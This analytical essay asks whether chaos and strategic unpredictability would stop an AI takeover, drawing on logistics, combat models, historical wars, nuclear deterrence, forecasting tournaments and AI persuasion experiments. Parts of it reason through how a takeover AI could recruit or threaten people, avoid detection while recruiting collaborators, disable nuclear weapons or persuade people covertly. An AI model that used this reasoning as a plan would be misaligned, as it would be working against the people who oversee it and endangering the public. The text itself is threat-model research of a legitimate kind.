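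Machines that fail independently are easier to plan for. Suppose an operation needs 1,000 delivery drones to arrive and each has a 70% chance of doing so. Sending 1,500 gives a better than 99% chance that enough will arrive, even though nobody can predict which ones will be lost. But a shared software fault, a storm or an opponent's jamming could stop the whole fleet.

### Does a takeover depend on cheap logistics?

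Some writers on AI risk think that many takeover scenarios rest on an unstated assumption that logistics will be easy for a superintelligence. If it had machines that could make almost anything from local materials, as Drexler imagined, it wouldn't need long supply chains. Without such machines, it would need chip factories, power stations and spare parts, all of which rely on human workers. On this view, automating enough of the economy to survive without people would be harder than killing or disabling them, since electricity grids could fail within days or weeks if nobody maintained them. The automation would take time, during which people could notice and respond.

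Critics reply that an AI wouldn't need to replace human industry at first. It could steal or earn money and then hire, trick or threaten people into doing the work. Even if civilization collapsed, they argue, a single AI with a solar panel and a couple of remote-controlled robots could salvage more chips and panels and slowly expand. Solar panels last for decades, and robots costing about $20,000 can already do simple household tasks. The AI could also make chips by methods too slow to be profitable today but much easier to set up.

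A powerful AI chip draws about 700 watts. A 400-watt solar panel produces about 80 watts averaged over day and night, so one chip needs about nine panels, plus batteries. A few salvaged chips could therefore run without a grid, but a data centre with 100,000 of them would need nearly 900,000 panels for the chips alone. A small group of machines might survive the collapse, but with far less computing power than the AI had before it.

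How quickly an AI could recover depends on how long its machines take to double in number. Growing from 1,000 robots to a billion takes about 20 doublings. That is five years if each doubling takes three months, and 40 years if each takes two years. Nobody has yet built an industrial system that copies itself without human help, so there is no measured doubling time. Both sides mostly accept that an AI could eventually run an economy alone, but they disagree about how long that would take.

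Chaos hardly matters to that disagreement. Once a factory has its machines, materials and power, small errors in machining, assembly and repair seldom affect total output, because operators can measure them, correct them or keep spares. But better process control can't prevent a chip supplier from refusing to sell, workers from striking, or a government from withholding a permit or banning an export, any of which can keep a factory from getting those inputs. Until an AI can make its own chips, power equipment and robots, the engineering route depends on people who have their own reasons to help or refuse.

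## War and the size of the margin

People who refuse to supply an AI may also fight it, and an actor seeking dominance may attack first, so war is hard to leave out of a plan for takeover. The engineering argument assumes that a large enough margin would win the war anyway. It therefore matters whether war is chaotic and whether the chaos decides who wins.

### Clausewitz's three magnets

The historian Beyerchen (1992) makes an influential case for treating war as chaotic. In *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, he argues that the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz understood every war as nonlinear, meaning that effects are out of proportion to their causes or that the whole differs from the sum of its parts.

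Beyerchen finds several sources of unpredictability in Clausewitz's *On War*. An enemy reacts to every move and often tries to change the rules. Friction, Clausewitz's word for the many small mishaps that slow an army, can turn one person's delay into a failed attack. Chance arises partly because nobody knows the starting conditions exactly or can calculate in advance which small details will matter.

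Friction and this kind of chance resemble chaos. An enemy's reactions involve strategic unpredictability, which gives the cleverer side an advantage. Clausewitz compared war to a game of cards, and good card players win over an evening without knowing the next hand.

Beyerchen's main image is a pendulum. Clausewitz wrote that a theory of war should hang among three tendencies (popular passion, chance and government policy) like an object suspended between three magnets. A real pendulum released over three equally strong magnets swings in a long, intricate pattern that nobody can repeat exactly. But the image depends on the magnets being equal. If one were far stronger than the others, the swings would still be hard to predict, but the pendulum would nearly always come to rest in the same place.

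This way of thinking has been popular with soldiers. Marinus writes in *Maneuverist No. 3* that chaos and complexity theory significantly influenced the 1997 revision of *Warfighting*, the US Marine Corps manual. *War Is the Storm* (2022) places complexity at the core of Clausewitz's theory. Valle (2000), in *Chaos, Complexity and Deterrence*, accepts that war is inherently chaotic but complains that people have "stretched and mangled" chaos theory to fit social questions. More precise claims have to come from models.

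### The square law

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described a battle with two equations. If B and R are the numbers of Blue and Red soldiers still fighting, then

dB/dt = −r · R

dR/dt = −b · B

Here r is the rate at which one Red soldier puts Blue soldiers out of action, and b is the rate at which one Blue soldier does the same to Red. It follows that the quantity b·B² − r·R² stays constant throughout the battle, because the losses on each side change its two terms equally. If it is positive, Blue still has soldiers when Red has none. Blue therefore wins a fight to the finish if

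b · B² > r · R²

Under Lanchester's square law, doubling an army's numbers does as much good as making each soldier four times as effective. If 1,000 soldiers fight 800 equally good ones, the larger army wins with √(1,000² − 800²) = 600 left. Against 500, it would have 866 left.

The law also shows how a larger margin protects against bad luck. An army with 10% more soldiers than its enemy loses its advantage if the enemy turns out to be 21% more effective than expected. With three times the enemy's numbers, it would still win unless the enemy were nine times as effective. These equations are not chaotic, and extra soldiers always help in them.

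Real battles don't follow Lanchester's square law closely. The Dupuy Institute lists nine attempts to test Lanchester's equations on historical land battles, alongside its *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts*. None of the nine could establish the square law. Lanchester had warned that special conditions on land might suspend or mask it. Many military models have similar problems. Davis and Blumenthal (1991) complained in *The Base of Sand Problem* that the US Defense Department was coming to depend on combat models that were seldom properly checked. The square law helps show how a margin could work, but we can't use it to calculate how large a margin a real army needs.

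### How decisions make a battle chaotic

Chaos can appear once commanders start making decisions. Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991), in *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, added rules for reinforcement and withdrawal to a simple square-law battle. Vinyard (2001), in *Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models*, gives the settings:

| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers lost per step | Red's strength ÷ 2,048 | Blue's strength ÷ 512 |
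| Calls for reinforcements if | Red has at least 4 times as many, or Blue is below 80% of its starting strength | Red has at most 2.5 times as many, or Red is below 80% of its starting strength |
| Withdraws if | Red has at least 10 times as many, or Blue is below 70% of its starting strength | Red has at most 1.5 times as many, or Red is below 70% of its starting strength |

Each side has five blocks of 300 reinforcements, and each block takes 70 steps to arrive. A Blue soldier is four times as effective as a Red one, so without reinforcements Red would need twice Blue's numbers to win.

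The fighting alone magnifies small differences very slowly, doubling them in at least 700 steps or so. Decisions about calling for reinforcements magnify them much faster. If Blue starts with 450 soldiers and Red with 1,120, Red has slightly less than 2.5 times Blue's numbers, so it calls for reinforcements at once. If it calls for a single block, it has about 1,360 soldiers after 70 steps. If Red had started with 1,130, it would have had slightly more than 2.5 times Blue's numbers and would not have called. It would then have had about 1,070 soldiers after 70 steps, nearly 300 fewer than in the first case.

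This difference can then affect Blue's decisions. Blue calls for help when it falls below 360 soldiers and withdraws when it falls below 315. If Red averages about 1,320 soldiers during the 70-step wait, Blue loses exactly the 45 soldiers in between. If Red is slightly stronger, it drives Blue off just before help arrives, but if it is slightly weaker, help arrives in time and Red faces an army almost twice the size. Each decision changes the numbers that trigger the next one, so small differences can keep growing.

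As a result, adding strength to one side can make that side's outcome worse, an effect called non-monotonicity. Vinyard ran the model for 69,451 combinations of starting strengths. With Blue at 450, raising Red from 700 to 1,800 flips the winner back and forth many times. With Blue at 900, Red starts to win at about 2,800 and keeps winning as it grows.

Part of the reason may be that a block of 300 is two-thirds of a 450-strong army but only a third of a 900-strong one, so a single decision matters less in the larger army. If so, what matters is both the ratio between the armies and the size of possible shocks relative to each army.

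### How much of the chaos is real

Vinyard then checked whether this behaviour was a quirk of a few starting strengths. The model has 18 settings, or nine Blue–Red pairs. For each pair, he mapped who won across a wide range of values and repeated this with 16 combinations of the other settings. These are the numbers of maps that contained at least some non-monotonic results:

| Pair of settings varied | Non-monotonic maps out of 16 |
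|---|---|
| Starting strength | 16 |
| Reinforcement delay | 16 |
| Rate of losses | 15 |
| Size of each reinforcement block | 14 |
| Force ratio that triggers reinforcement | 13 |
| Losses that trigger reinforcement | 3 |
| Number of reinforcement blocks | 1 |
| Force ratio that triggers withdrawal | 0 |
| Losses that trigger withdrawal | 0 |

In total, 78 of the 144 maps (54%) were non-monotonic. This doesn't mean 54% of battles are chaotic, because a map counted as non-monotonic even if most of it was regular, and Vinyard kept the other settings near their original values, where the two sides were fairly well matched.

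The irregular results also depend on both sides having exact numbers. Vinyard let most settings vary at random by up to 5% either way, randomized the loss rates, and fought each battle 1,000 times. In the best versions, the irregular pattern of alternating wins became a band of uncertain outcomes, with Red almost sure to win on one side and Blue on the other. But some ways of adding randomness made the irregularity worse. Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, had already found that the results depend on where a modeller adds randomness and how much.

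Other researchers attributed the irregularity to how the model's commanders made decisions. Vinyard reports that the analyst Cooper removed it from the cases he examined by letting each side count its reserves before deciding to withdraw. Huber and Tolk largely eliminated it with rules based on each side's mission. A real general would presumably not abandon a battle just before 300 fresh soldiers arrived, and a superhuman one should be even less likely to.

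*Convergence, oscillations, and chaos in a discrete model of combat* (2002) proves that another battle model can also be chaotic, and traces the sudden jumps in its behaviour to the defender's rule for withdrawing. Vinyard mentions that analysts also found non-monotonic results in a much larger US Army model. Such results are a serious problem for anyone using these models to choose weapons. As *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997) explains, even comparing two options requires a model in which more combat power never leads to a worse outcome.

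Dewar and colleagues showed that simple decisions and delays are enough to produce chaos in a combat model, but warned that this might not reflect chaos on the battlefield. It is an open question whether real commanders behave enough like the model for the result to matter.

### The margin argument

The engineering argument depends only on the modest claim that a large enough lead makes the winner of a war predictable, even when the course of the war is not. The model gives this claim some support, since its irregular results occur in only one region.

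A rough calculation shows how large the lead has to be. Suppose a war's result depends on the difference in strength between the two sides plus luck, and luck follows a bell curve. The table gives the stronger side's lead in standard deviations of luck. It also gives the chance of winning 20 such wars in a row, since complete dominance might require beating many opponents.

| Lead, in standard deviations of luck | Chance of winning one war | Chance of winning 20 in a row |
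|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 3% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 63% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 4 | 99.997% | 99.9% |

An actor that would very probably win any single war could still be likely to lose at least one if it had to fight many. A moderately larger lead solves this problem without requiring the actor to forecast any battle.

The calculation leaves out two difficulties. Opponents can try to shrink the lead by fighting in ways that make the leader's strength matter less. A loser may also be able to do terrible damage, in which case winning isn't enough.

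### Does the stronger side win?

The historical evidence is mixed, partly because strength is hard to measure. The standard index, described in *The Balance of Power and War*, combines a country's shares of the world's military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, energy use, population and urban population. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the ratio between two countries' scores predicted the outcomes of military disputes barely better than guessing.

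Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to combine the same data in a different way, and their measure predicted outcomes ten times as well as the index. Much of the failure therefore came from the index and not from chaos, which makes it weaker evidence against the margin argument. But the index predicted almost nothing, so a tenfold improvement may still be modest. Military disputes also include threats and skirmishes, in which neither country uses most of its strength, so they are a weak test of what happens when one side commits everything.

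Wars between very unequal opponents are a more direct test. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, halved the result for the stronger side because it usually had commitments elsewhere, and kept wars in which it was still at least five times as strong. The weaker side won nearly 30% of them. The French Ministry of Defence's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2013), a summary of his later book, gives the trend:

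| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

Arreguín-Toft attributes the outcomes to the two sides' strategies. A direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect approach, such as guerrilla war or bombing cities, tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight. When both sides used the same approach, the stronger side won 76% of the time. When they used opposite approaches, the weaker side won 63% of the time. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, nearly five years on average compared with less than three for the others.

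In Vietnam, the United States had an advantage of about 53 to 1 on this measure. American forces were so successful in pitched battles that North Vietnam moved more of its effort into guerrilla war. This shift is an example of strategic unpredictability, and it shows how an intelligent opponent can make a margin much less useful.

But opposite approaches can't explain most of the trend. Their share of these wars rose from 5.9% in the first period to 22.2% in the last. At the average success rates for each approach, that increase would raise the weaker side's share of victories only from about 26% to 33%, while the actual share rose from 12% to 51%.

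How valuable a margin looks also depends on how victory is defined. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, which makes margins look less valuable. But the book version, *How the Weak Win Wars*, counted Afghanistan in 2002 as a quick American victory, though the Taliban returned to power in 2021.

In most of these defeats, the stronger country could have gone on fighting but decided that the war wasn't worth continuing. An AI might have no voters to satisfy or soldiers to mourn. Arreguín-Toft also argues that guerrilla war works only if the attacker shows some restraint towards civilians, and that brutal attackers usually defeat it. An AI indifferent to human life would not show that restraint, though it would have to worry about resistance if it still needed people to run its factories. Large advantages in population and soldiers have often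 failed to bring political control, but those cases are weaker evidence about an attacker that doesn't need the population's cooperation.

### The conquistadors

A few conquests seem to show the opposite, with tiny forces defeating huge societies. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, discusses Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. Afonso usually had only about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo argues from these cases that an actor need not be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it can take over.

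Local allies are a large part of the explanation. They made up about 98% of Cortés's army, and he quickly used them against neighbouring states as well. On this view, an AI could start with a small advantage in technology and strategy, exploit existing quarrels and recruit from the people it was conquering.

Critics reply that disease was a major cause of the conquests in the Americas and has no close parallel in a contest of strategy. Kokotajlo answers that disease played no part in Afonso's success, so it can't be necessary for this kind of conquest. Critics also doubt that Europeans had a large technological lead at the time. If they are right, diplomacy and luck explain these cases better than engineering does.

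Kokotajlo acknowledged that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion. The bigger problem is that he chose three successes. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida, and only four of the expedition's members are known to have survived its overland journey. The conquests show that a small force can sometimes win without long-range forecasts, but not that it would do so reliably.

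### Forecasting the Gulf War

The 1991 Gulf War is a good example of a large margin in a conventional war, and several people published forecasts before it. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States assembled a coalition to drive its army out. The Dupuy Institute compares these predictions of American losses:

| Forecast | Killed and wounded | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Press report of official estimates, September 1990 | 20,000–30,000 | Not given separately |
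| Military medical staff, December 1990 | 20,000 | 7,000 |
| Barry Posen, political scientist | 4,000–10,000 | 1,000 in the lower estimate |
| Joshua Epstein, military analyst | 3,000–16,000 | 1,049–4,136 |
| John Mearsheimer, political scientist | Not given | Fewer than 1,000 |

The ground war lasted about 100 hours. Posen and Epstein had both expected two or three weeks of ground fighting. Fewer than 150 Americans died in combat during the whole conflict. Epstein's lowest estimate of deaths was about seven times too high, and the medical staff's was nearly fifty times too high.

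Some early official estimates probably assumed a frontal attack with a smaller force, a plan the commanders later abandoned. But as late as February 1991, army personnel planners expected 20,000 casualties in the first five days. Mearsheimer, who used no computer model, came closest. He compared the quality of the two armies and expected victory within a week, although he too failed to foresee the long air campaign.

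Posen, Epstein and Mearsheimer all correctly predicted the winner of the 1991 Gulf War, which fits the margin argument. They had much more trouble predicting casualties, mostly because they underestimated the margin. One lopsided war can't establish a rule, and this one left Saddam Hussein in power for another 12 years. Driving an army out of a small country is also much easier than dominating everyone completely.

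### Drones and AI

The war in Ukraine shows how software can change a military balance, and how quickly an opponent can respond. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but AI guidance lets the drone finish its attack without that link. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

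At a 15% hit rate, an army needs nearly seven drones for each hit, but at 75% it needs fewer than one and a half. If the square law applied, making every drone five times as effective would strengthen the army as much as having 2.2 times as many. This is a large gain from better software, and it did not require forecasting the war.

Drones can also strike where the enemy feels safe. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 of them deep into Russia in trucks and used them to attack several air bases. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated it had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10 of those. The operation took more than 18 months to prepare, so a long secret plan can succeed during an unpredictable war.

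Neither side has turned such advantages into a decisive lead. Both copy successful designs, and both fly drones on long optical fibres that radio jammers can't affect. Russia captured less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2025. Each side is trying to control the war's course while its opponent pushes it the other way. But this is evidence about two sides that learn at similar speeds, and a much more capable AI might improve its weapons faster than anyone could copy them.

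### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case where a large margin may not be enough. Valle thought American military superiority would ensure victory for most practical purposes, despite the chaos of war. But he pointed out that weaker countries might not try to win, and could instead deter the United States by threatening unacceptable damage to it or its allies.

Suppose an attacker has to destroy 200 nuclear weapons before anyone can use them, and has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average, two survive. If the chances are independent, the probability that none survives is only

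0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

Raising the success rate to 99.9% per weapon increases the chance of destroying them all to 82%. For a 99% chance, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.995% per weapon. Having ten times as many soldiers or factories hardly helps unless it makes the strike more reliable. A single surviving weapon could destroy a city, whereas a delivery fleet can lose hundreds of drones and still do its job.

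Some of the weapons may be on submarines that the attacker has to find first. Missile defences could stop a few surviving weapons, and sabotage could disable many at once, but a mistaken assumption about either could also cause many failures at once. The attacker can't test the whole plan in advance and may have no chance to correct a mistake.

Aschenbrenner's view that a lead in AI could overcome nuclear deterrents therefore depends on disabling them with near-perfect reliability, or on an attacker willing to accept retaliation. A government would usually find even a 1% chance of losing several cities intolerable. The threat to cities might not deter an AI with copies in many countries, and its enemies might not know where to aim. Retaliation would still deter it if it depended on the power stations and chip factories that a nuclear war would destroy.

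Deterrence also depends on how each side reads the other. Valle proposed equations for testing whether deterrence could become chaotic, but he left the question open. In 2026 Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, reported 21 simulated nuclear crises in which AI models led the opposing countries. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and threats more often provoked the opponent than made it back down. Nothing real was at stake, so the games are weak evidence of how the models would act in a real crisis. But they give no reason to expect more capable planners to make nuclear confrontations safer or easier to predict. An actor with an overwhelming conventional lead would still need a way to prevent retaliation or avoid the war.

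## Politics and markets

An actor that wants to avoid a war can try to get its way through politics or money. Both depend on how other people respond, so much of the unpredictability probably comes from strategy rather than chaos. For example, a poll that shows a candidate losing can lead more of that candidate's supporters to vote.

The two kinds of unpredictability can also occur together, because people who keep adjusting to one another can produce chaos in the strict sense.

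### Players who never settle

Game theorists usually look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Nobody knows the equilibrium for chess. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) asked what happens when two players learn from experience in a game too complicated to solve.

In their simulations, which appeared in a journal in 2013, each player had 50 possible moves. The researchers drew the payoffs at random and then kept them fixed. At every step, each player updated a score Q for each move:

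new Q = (1 − α) · old Q + payoff

The payoff is what the move would earn on average against the opponent's current strategy. Players choose a move with probability proportional to e^(βQ). α is how quickly players forget, and β is how strongly they favour moves that have done well. If α is 0.01, a payoff loses half its influence after about 69 steps. Experimental economists have found that learning rules of this type describe real people reasonably well.

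Play usually settled down if one player's gains were close to the other's losses and both forgot quickly. If their payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long, the players often kept adjusting to each other indefinitely, and their strategies changed chaotically. In the most complex cases, a player favoured a move briefly and then almost never used it for a long time. Payoffs alternated between calm periods and violent swings, much as prices do in financial markets.

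Adding players makes chaos more likely. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) showed that in complicated games, the range of settings where play settles shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found that learning may be chaotic even with only two players who have two moves each.

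Politics has many players with long memories, whose interests partly conflict and partly overlap, so these models suggest that it could be chaotic. Galla and Farmer compared their settings with experiments on people and concluded that real decisions may well fall near or inside the chaotic range, though most of those experiments used games with few moves. But the simulated players only react to past payoffs, while real politicians reason about what their opponents will do next, make agreements and change the rules. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* leaves open whether this kind of chaos occurs among real players. The models make it plausible that politics could stay unsettled without any outside shock, but they don't show how far ahead any actual government could be predicted.

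It is also unclear how much a cleverer player would gain. If the opponent's strategy follows a cycle or simple chaos, Galla and Farmer think a careful observer could collect enough data to predict it. In more complex chaos, no reasonable amount of past data would be enough, and they conjecture that some games are impossible to learn by any method that relies on such data. An AI that could read its opponents' messages would have other information, so hacking might help it more than better statistical methods would.

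Galla and Farmer think complex chaos is likely in financial markets, but researchers looking for simple chaos in market data have found little firm evidence of it.

### How far ahead people can forecast politics

Systematic research on political forecasts began after the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

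Later tournaments identified "superforecasters", people who consistently predict better than others. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner reported that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were 100 days ahead. Skill can greatly extend useful foresight within the first year. But Tetlock's earlier research found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

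Knowing a subject well doesn't necessarily make someone better at forecasting it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject specialists were about equally accurate.

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, a project of researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. Systems like this do best where there is already fighting, because wars tend to continue. The outbreak of war in a peaceful country is much harder to predict.

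Accuracy alone can be misleading for rare events. Suppose war breaks out in 2 of 150 peaceful countries in a year. A forecaster who predicts peace everywhere is right about 98.7% of the countries but misses both wars. A forecaster who warns of war in ten countries, including one of the two where it breaks out, is right about only 93.3% but is far more useful to anyone who can prepare.

### AI forecasters catch up

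The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems and professional human forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question for a team of the best AI forecasters against a team of professionals. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | AI team's score |
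|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Luck could easily explain the gap between the two teams in either 2026 season. On the 99 questions both teams answered in the spring, the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Individually, nine of the ten human professionals beat every AI in the spring, and four did so in the summer.

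Another comparison, ForecastBench, uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance, the score is 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from October 2025, reported scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that AI would match them in late 2026.

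AI systems may already forecast as well as superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

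However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the AI systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts for question difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports other objections. Many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where access to data may matter more than judgement. With several AI systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually come out ahead by chance. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the objections are reasonable.

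### Is AI lengthening the horizon?

Most of this evidence concerns events a few weeks or months away. Metaculus's spring questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, all had answers by May. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that ForecastBench questions range from a week to ten years ahead, but most of those with answers so far were short-range.

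AI has therefore caught up with the best human forecasters over periods where people could already forecast. To show that it can extend how far ahead events can be forecast, it would have to beat historical averages over periods where the best human forecasters can't. Testing whether today's systems can do this five years ahead will take five years.

One apparent exception is *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026), which gives these accuracy figures for geopolitical predictions:

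| Distance ahead | Specialized AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 73.2% | 68.4% |
| 2 years | 67.1% | 61.8% |
| 3 years | 62.3% | 57.9% |
| 5 years | 58.6% | 54.2% |

The AI forecasts about as well two years ahead as people do one year ahead, so, taken at face value, it can forecast roughly a year further. But a five-year test of a new system has to use past events, and the system's training data may have included their outcomes. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) explains that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know what happened is unreliable, and instead studies how models reasoned about a war that began after their training. This approach avoids the problem but can't yet test long forecasts.

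The reasons for AI's recent success also suggest better forecasts within the existing horizon. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) attributes much of that success to speed. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. Such research gives an AI a better picture of the present, but if errors grow exponentially, this lets it forecast only slightly further ahead. Beyond the horizon, Barak and Edelman expect simple rules to do as well as any other method.

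A planner also needs to know what would happen if it acted differently. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers he spoke to thought the systems were still worse than the best superforecasters.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose recessions are more common after the opposition wins an election. This may be because voters turn against the government when the economy is already weak, in which case helping the government win wouldn't prevent a recession. To separate cause from correlation, the institute is testing AI on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a real country.

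Forecasters have also been poor at predicting AI progress. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year, and it solved one. An AI planning to outpace rivals that have their own AI would need to forecast this kind of progress well.

### Persuasion and brain chaos

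An AI can also try to change what people will do. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. The AI moved them an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed.

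The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, though about 30% of the claims in the most persuasive set-ups were inaccurate. A month after conversations with one of the models, 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters who chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It wrote messages of almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it matched but did not beat debaters who had practised against it.

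AI also drew larger donations than professional fundraisers did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants in the opinion experiments again, typically ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An AI that needed lasting support would therefore have to keep talking to people.

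Persuasion also works less well when people don't set out to discuss the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For some participants, it secretly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points and the secret campaign by 1.

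The secret campaign had few opportunities to persuade people, because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants in that group never saw it do so. Participants who saw more mentions were no more persuaded. The group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it. A company could push harder, but people would then be more likely to notice. Velez and colleagues still warn that a small effect could matter in a close election.

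Heninger and Johnson expect chaos in the brain to make people harder to manipulate, because nobody could simulate a particular person accurately. AI Impacts adds that this chaos should make people less vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are images or texts designed to trigger one precise response.

The 2025 experiments fit part of this argument. Giving the AI personal information about its listener added less than one point to its effect, but the AI still persuaded people with arguments that work on average. If a message wins over one person in ten, it will win over about 1,000 people out of 10,000, even if nobody can predict which ones. Chaos in the brain may rule out perfect control of one person but still leave plenty of room to influence a crowd. The results also count against Barak and Edelman's doubts about social manipulation, at least in short conversations.

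None of these experiments measured brain chaos, and there are simpler explanations for the observed limits. People forget, talk about other things and dislike a chatbot that seems biased. The experiments also provide little evidence about the effects of months of private contact with one official or engineer, or of bribes and threats.

An AI might need to recruit only a few such people, but a secret plot may fail if even one person reports it, whereas mass persuasion can tolerate many failures. Suppose the AI approaches 200 people, each with an independent 5% chance of agreeing to help. It can expect ten recruits and is almost certain to get at least one. But if each of the 190 people expected to refuse has a 1% chance of reporting the approach, there is an 85% chance that at least one will.

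### Many small bets and one large one

A small advantage in prediction is worth much more to someone who can use it repeatedly. Suppose an AI has a 51% chance of winning an even-money bet, one in which it gains or loses the same amount. If it makes 10,000 independent bets of equal size, it can expect 5,100 wins. The standard deviation is

√(10,000 × 0.51 × 0.49) ≈ 50

The expected number of wins is therefore two standard deviations above the 5,000 needed to break even, which gives about a 98% chance of a profit. If the AI has the same 51% chance of success in a single attempt to seize power, it has a 49% chance of failure and may not get another attempt.

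Real bets are not independent, because a financial crisis, a change in interest rates or a mistake in the AI's model can make thousands of them fail together. If the correlation between any two of the 10,000 bets is only 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 50 wins to about 500, and the chance of a profit drops to roughly 58%. Placing a million bets with the same correlation would hardly raise that chance, because adding bets does not average out the risks they share.

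Profitable bets are also limited in size. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, the market price is 50 cents and the AI correctly puts the chance at 51%. It expects to make 1 cent on each contract at that price, but its own purchases push the price up. If the price rises by 1 cent for every 10,000 contracts it buys, the advantage disappears after 10,000. Its total expected profit is about $50, whether it has $10,000 or $10 billion to spend.

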